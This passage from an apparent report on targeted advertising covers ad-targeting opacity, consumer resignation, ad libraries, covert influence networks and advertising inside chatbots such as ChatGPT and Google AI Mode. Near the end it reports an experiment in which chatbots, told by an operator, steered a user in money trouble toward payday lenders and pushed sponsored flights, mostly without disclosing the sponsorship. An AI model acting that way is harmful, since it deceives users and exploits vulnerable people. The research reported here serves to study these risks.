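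Recognising an advertisement also doesn't reveal how it was targeted. The pensioner who sees the waste company's logo knows that it is an advertisement, but not that the software chose the heating-bill version because similar people had clicked on it. Facebook has long offered a "Why am I seeing this?" button to explain its targeting. Andreou and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations by targeting advertisements at volunteers. They found that when an advertiser targeted people by several characteristics, Facebook's explanation showed only one, generally the one shared by the most people. A woman targeted for being pregnant and living in a certain city might learn only about the city.

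### Knowing about tracking and giving up

Most people know that companies track them. Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015), in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, surveyed 1,506 Americans to find out why they put up with it. Ninety-one percent disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for collecting information about them without their knowledge, although the advertising industry usually says that people willingly exchange data for discounts and free services. 84 percent wanted control over what marketers could learn, and 65 percent had come to accept that they had little. The researchers described the 58 percent who agreed with both statements as resigned. People who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned, so the attitude doesn't come from ignorance.

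Draper and Turow (2019) later argued, in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, that companies encourage this feeling with long privacy policies and settings that are hard to find. The feeling was still common in 2023, when 73 percent of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey said they had little or no control over what companies do with their data.

People's behavior when refusing is easy supports this interpretation. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most users refused. If they had been content with the exchange, more would presumably have agreed.

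Resignation can hide manipulation from everyone except the person who feels it, who already suspects something. Investigators and companies often treat complaints as a warning sign, and resigned people don't complain. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that advertising had not affected the company's measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the advertisements. This could mean that people found the advertisements useful or harmless, that they ignored them as they ignore most advertising, or that they saw no point in objecting.

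The surveys measure how people feel about data collection, though, and none shows that people resigned to it are easier to persuade.

### Messages that nobody else sees

When a newspaper prints a misleading advertisement, competitors, journalists and regulators can read it. A targeted advertisement may reach only a few hundred people, each of whom sees it alone for a few seconds. The waste company could tell parents that the plant will burn less waste than it does now and tell the local builders that it will expand, and neither group might ever learn what the other was told.

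The main answer to this problem is the advertisement library, a public archive of the advertisements a platform has run. Facebook opened one for political advertisements in 2018. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a searchable archive of every advertisement, political or not, for a year after it last ran. Each entry must name the advertiser and whoever paid for the advertisement, and give the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached.

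Researchers have used the libraries to expose real campaigns. *No Embargo in Sight* (2024), a report by the European non-profit AI Forensics, draws on Meta's library to describe a pro-Russian network whose advertisements reached 38 million accounts in France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024. Meta had identified fewer than a fifth of these advertisements as political. Meta's more recent statement that it usually blocks Doppelganger's advertisements in time could also be true, since the company has had more than two years to improve, but unlike the AI Forensics figures, it comes from Meta itself.

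Archives of political advertisements depend on somebody recognising that an advertisement is political. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat et al., 2022) examined 33.8 million Facebook advertisements. Among those that advertisers had not declared as political, Facebook missed 61 percent more political advertisements than it caught. In the United States, 55 percent of the undeclared advertisements it labelled political were not. Facebook performed much worse in some other countries.

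The quality of advertisement archives also varies between companies. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because of defects in its archive. Even a complete archive could list the 500 versions of an advertisement and the criteria the advertiser chose, but not the predictions that determined who saw which version. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, an archive that listed only the requested audience would have shown the same criteria for the cashier and lumber jobs.

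A shared record exists for much of European advertising, but it has gaps and helps only if someone examines it. Chatbot advertising has less of a shared record. ChatGPT users can open a history of the advertisements they have seen, with times and brand names, but each history is private. The Digital Services Act's requirement to keep an advertising archive is expected to apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

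### Covert campaigns that look like marketing

The last form of the argument is that investigators can't tell a covert campaign from the ordinary commerce around it. In two of the influence operations that Anthropic reported in September 2026, the French agency's news sites and the Kenyan political posts, the operator was an advertising or marketing firm that also carried on its normal business. The Kenyan operator turned a shop's promotion into a series of posts that looked like ordinary people talking, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic notes that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to shape public discussion, so the operation would hardly have stood out.

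Covert networks also buy advertising directly. In the first half of 2026, Meta removed a network that ran from France and Spain and targeted France and seven African countries, including Mali, Senegal and Cameroon. The network used foreign freelancers, who were probably working for Russians. Meta restricts political advertising, so the operators advertised patriotic pages with no political content, then posted political material to the followers they attracted, without paying to promote it. They spent about $21,400 on advertising, and their pages and Instagram accounts had nearly 190,000 followers by the end. That is about 11 cents per follower if the advertisements produced all of them, compared with at least $16 for the fake think tank described earlier. Neither figure measures how many followers read the material.

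Another network Meta removed, which promoted the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev to Americans, placed a flattering article on a website that publishes stories for a fee, then advertised it. The network also advertised genuine Reuters and Politico stories about him. A fact-checker would have found nothing wrong with those stories. As with the martini drinker's friends, the only deception was about who had arranged for people to read them. The network's other trick, described earlier, was to advertise the results of surveys with leading questions, which commercial marketers also do.

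These cases strongly support the claim that covert campaigns can resemble marketing, but the people behind each network lied about who they were. Once investigators knew that, there was little doubt that it was manipulation. Advertising gives a campaign more reach, but it also leaves a paper trail and exposes the operator to checks that free posts avoid, because the platform reviews the material and needs a means of payment.

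### Advertising inside chatbots

In 2024, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. PYMNTS cites a report that OpenAI told investors to expect $11 billion in 2027.

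Only adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see the advertisements, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. The software chooses advertisements based on the topic of the conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, on past chats and earlier responses to advertising. OpenAI labels the advertisements as sponsored, separates them visually from the answer, and keeps them away from sensitive or regulated topics "like health, mental health or politics". Advertisers receive total views and clicks but do not receive conversations.

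Google sells advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google extended them to ten more countries in October 2026, including India, Canada and Nigeria, and promised to label them clearly. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) lists Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom as next. In the United States, advertisements can now appear under follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes a conversation in which sponsored phones and phone cases followed two of the answers. American advertisers can't opt out of these placements, and Google doesn't tell them at which point in a conversation their advertisements appeared, so they may not know what the user had just been told.

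Plans for advertising in chatbots change quickly. In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot app, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). Less than 11 months later, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reported that Google would use conversations in the app to identify when people might want to buy something. Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot since 2023. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads.

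### The promise of independent answers

OpenAI's main promise about advertising is that it doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) quotes a company representative saying that advertisements "do not influence the core organic model". OpenAI gave more detail about the system in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply while another turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, finds advertisements that might fit, and has a language model nominate candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that, before an auction takes place, this model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation.

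If this description is right, a shoe company can't pay ChatGPT to recommend its shoes, but advertising could still influence its answers more slowly. OpenAI earns more when people have conversations that attract advertisers, and it also decides how to train the model. If it ever rewarded the model for something that correlated with advertising revenue, such as longer discussions of what to buy, the answers could drift in that direction without any advertisement entering the system. There is no evidence that this has happened.

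An outsider could test the promise by comparing how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising. This would probably take thousands of answers, like the audits discussed earlier, and the auditor would need to compare the brand with similar brands that didn't advertise. But brands often advertise when they launch something new, which might earn them more recommendations anyway.

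The promise also doesn't cover the advertisements themselves. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user click an advertisement to start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. A user who has spent 20 minutes getting impartial advice about mattresses can then continue, in the same app, with an agent that works for a mattress company. The advertisement is labelled, so the user should know this. But the agent resembles the openly persuasive chatbot in the book-shopping experiment, and labels did little to reduce that chatbot's influence.

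### Whether personal targeting persuades

Critics and defenders of targeting both tend to assume that it works. The best-known evidence is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), in which Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. They inferred personality from the pages people had liked. One beauty company's advertisement showed extraverts a woman dancing in a crowd and introverts a quiet, solitary scene. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or generic ones.

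The gain was large only in relative terms. The beauty advertisements reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) also objected that the experiment was not properly randomised. Facebook's software decided which members of each audience saw each advertisement, so the people who saw the matching version may already have been more likely to buy.

Studies of political messages have found less benefit from targeting. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested many messages in advance and used machine learning to choose the best one for each person. This approach outperformed simpler strategies, including showing everyone the single best message, by 70 percent or more on average. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of two issues, and using more than one fact about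 a person did not increase it. A campaign that knew only which party each voter preferred might have done as well as one with a full profile.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, tailoring some of them to the recipient's age, sex, politics and other characteristics. The messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the untailored ones. The Reddit experiment and the large British study of chatbots, both described earlier, also found little or no benefit from using personal information.

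Other experiments have found an advantage for personalized messages. In several experiments by Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), with 1,788 people in total, participants generally rated ChatGPT's messages as more persuasive when they were tailored to the reader's personality. Most of the outcomes were people's own ratings of a message. In a separate experiment, 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4, and GPT-4 did clearly better than human opponents only when it had some facts about the person it was arguing with.

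This evidence suggests that tailoring a message to someone's psychology has a small and unreliable effect. Finding the right people to show it to seems to help more. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues used experiments on Meta's platforms to estimate that losing data about people's activity elsewhere online would raise the typical cost of gaining a customer by about a third. A running-shoe company, for example, saves money if it can avoid advertising to people who never run.

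Even that gain is easy to exaggerate, because the auction selects ads by predicted purchases rather than by how much they persuade. Suppose one group of people has a 5 percent chance of buying something whether or not they see an advertisement, and the advertisement raises a second group's chance from 1 to 2 percent. The software will show the advertisement to the first group, which buys 50 items for every 1,000 showings, although the advertisement causes none of those sales. The same number of showings to the second group would have caused ten sales.

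### Finding weaknesses without looking for them

In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), the legal scholar Ryan Calo gave an early version of the main objection to targeting. He argued that a company with enough data can discover how each customer departs from rational behaviour and approach them when they are most vulnerable. Measuring an advertisement's average effect doesn't answer this objection, because the objection is about the people on whom the advertisement works unusually well.

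The auction could produce that result without anyone wanting it. Suppose a casino can afford to show its advertisement to 1,000 of the 100,000 people in a city. One percent of them are problem gamblers, who have a 5 percent chance of depositing money after seeing it, while everyone else has a 0.1 percent chance. Showing it to random people would bring in one or two deposits. Software that perfectly predicted each person's chance of depositing would show it to the 1,000 problem gamblers and bring in about 50. The casino asked only for deposits, and the software uses a pattern of late-night browsing associated with past deposits, with no category for problem gamblers. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires intention, which is disputed, as described at the start.

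A recent experiment shows that chatbots can do something similar when told to. Maier and colleagues instructed models to promote certain payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe money troubles. Ten open-weight models named the lenders in 95.8 percent of 1,000 trials, and two older OpenAI models named them in all 200. The researchers counted any mention of a lender, including occasional warnings against one, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this made little difference. In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline. The open-weight models mentioned a more expensive sponsored flight 42 percent of the time, and in 72 percent of those cases they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

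The models were following an operator's instructions, and nothing suggests that a major chatbot has received similar ones. OpenAI's rule against advertising near sensitive or regulated topics might cover loans, although its published examples do not include debt.

Most targeted advertising is probably as harmless as its defenders suggest, and they have several good replies to critics. Advertisements pay for services that more than a billion people use free, and a person with a sore knee may be glad to hear of a clinic. Companies label the advertisements, and in the EU they may not target them using profiles of children or profiles based on sensitive data such as religion or health. The effects are usually too small to measure without very large experiments. But these replies are mainly about the typical advertisement, and the casino in the example makes almost all its profits from an unusual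 group of people.

The disagreement would be easier to settle if platforms published data on who responds to advertisements for gambling, loans and diet products, with enough detail to show whether a small vulnerable group accounts for most of the sales. Platforms have this data for any campaign that optimises for purchases, but advertisement libraries don't include it.

### Where European law draws the line

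Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. One ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

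The ban sets a much higher threshold than this report's definition of manipulation. It almost certainly wouldn't cover the book-shopping chatbot that concealed its aim, because choosing the wrong novel doesn't cause significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws. The payday-loan case is closer to what the Act prohibits. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from 2025, give the example of AI that targets people in severe financial difficulty with ads for predatory financial products.

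Enforcing the ban may be difficult. An investigator who obtains a company's internal instructions could show what the company was aiming for. If the investigator can't get them, or if none exist, as would be the case with the casino's software, the investigator would have to prove that the system changed people's decisions, which even advertisers struggle to do.

### Political advertising after the platforms withdrew

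The EU has stricter rules for political advertising. Since 10 October 2025, a regulation has required every political advertisement to carry a label, with a notice of who paid, how much, which vote it concerns and whether it was targeted. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people provided and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising, and may not profile them by characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertisements. The definition of political advertising covers campaigning about a local referendum, so if the incinerator towns held one, the waste company's heating-bill advertisements would probably count.

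The law was meant to make political advertising transparent, but Google and Meta, the largest sellers of online advertising, responded by ending political ads in the EU before the rules took effect. Both said the requirements were too complicated and legally uncertain. TikTok already banned political ads.

The withdrawal closed the main legal outlets for manipulative advertising, but it also deprived small parties and residents' groups of a cheap way to reach voters, since a Facebook campaign had cost them only a few hundred euros. It does less to stop a sponsor who lies. An operator who would have used a false name under the new rules can instead present the advertisement as non-political, as the French and Spanish network did with its patriotic pages. The platform then has to recognise that the advertisement is political without a declaration, which Facebook did badly in Le Pochat and colleagues'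 audit. Honest political advertisements have also largely disappeared from the archives for this period, so researchers have less to compare a suspicious one with.
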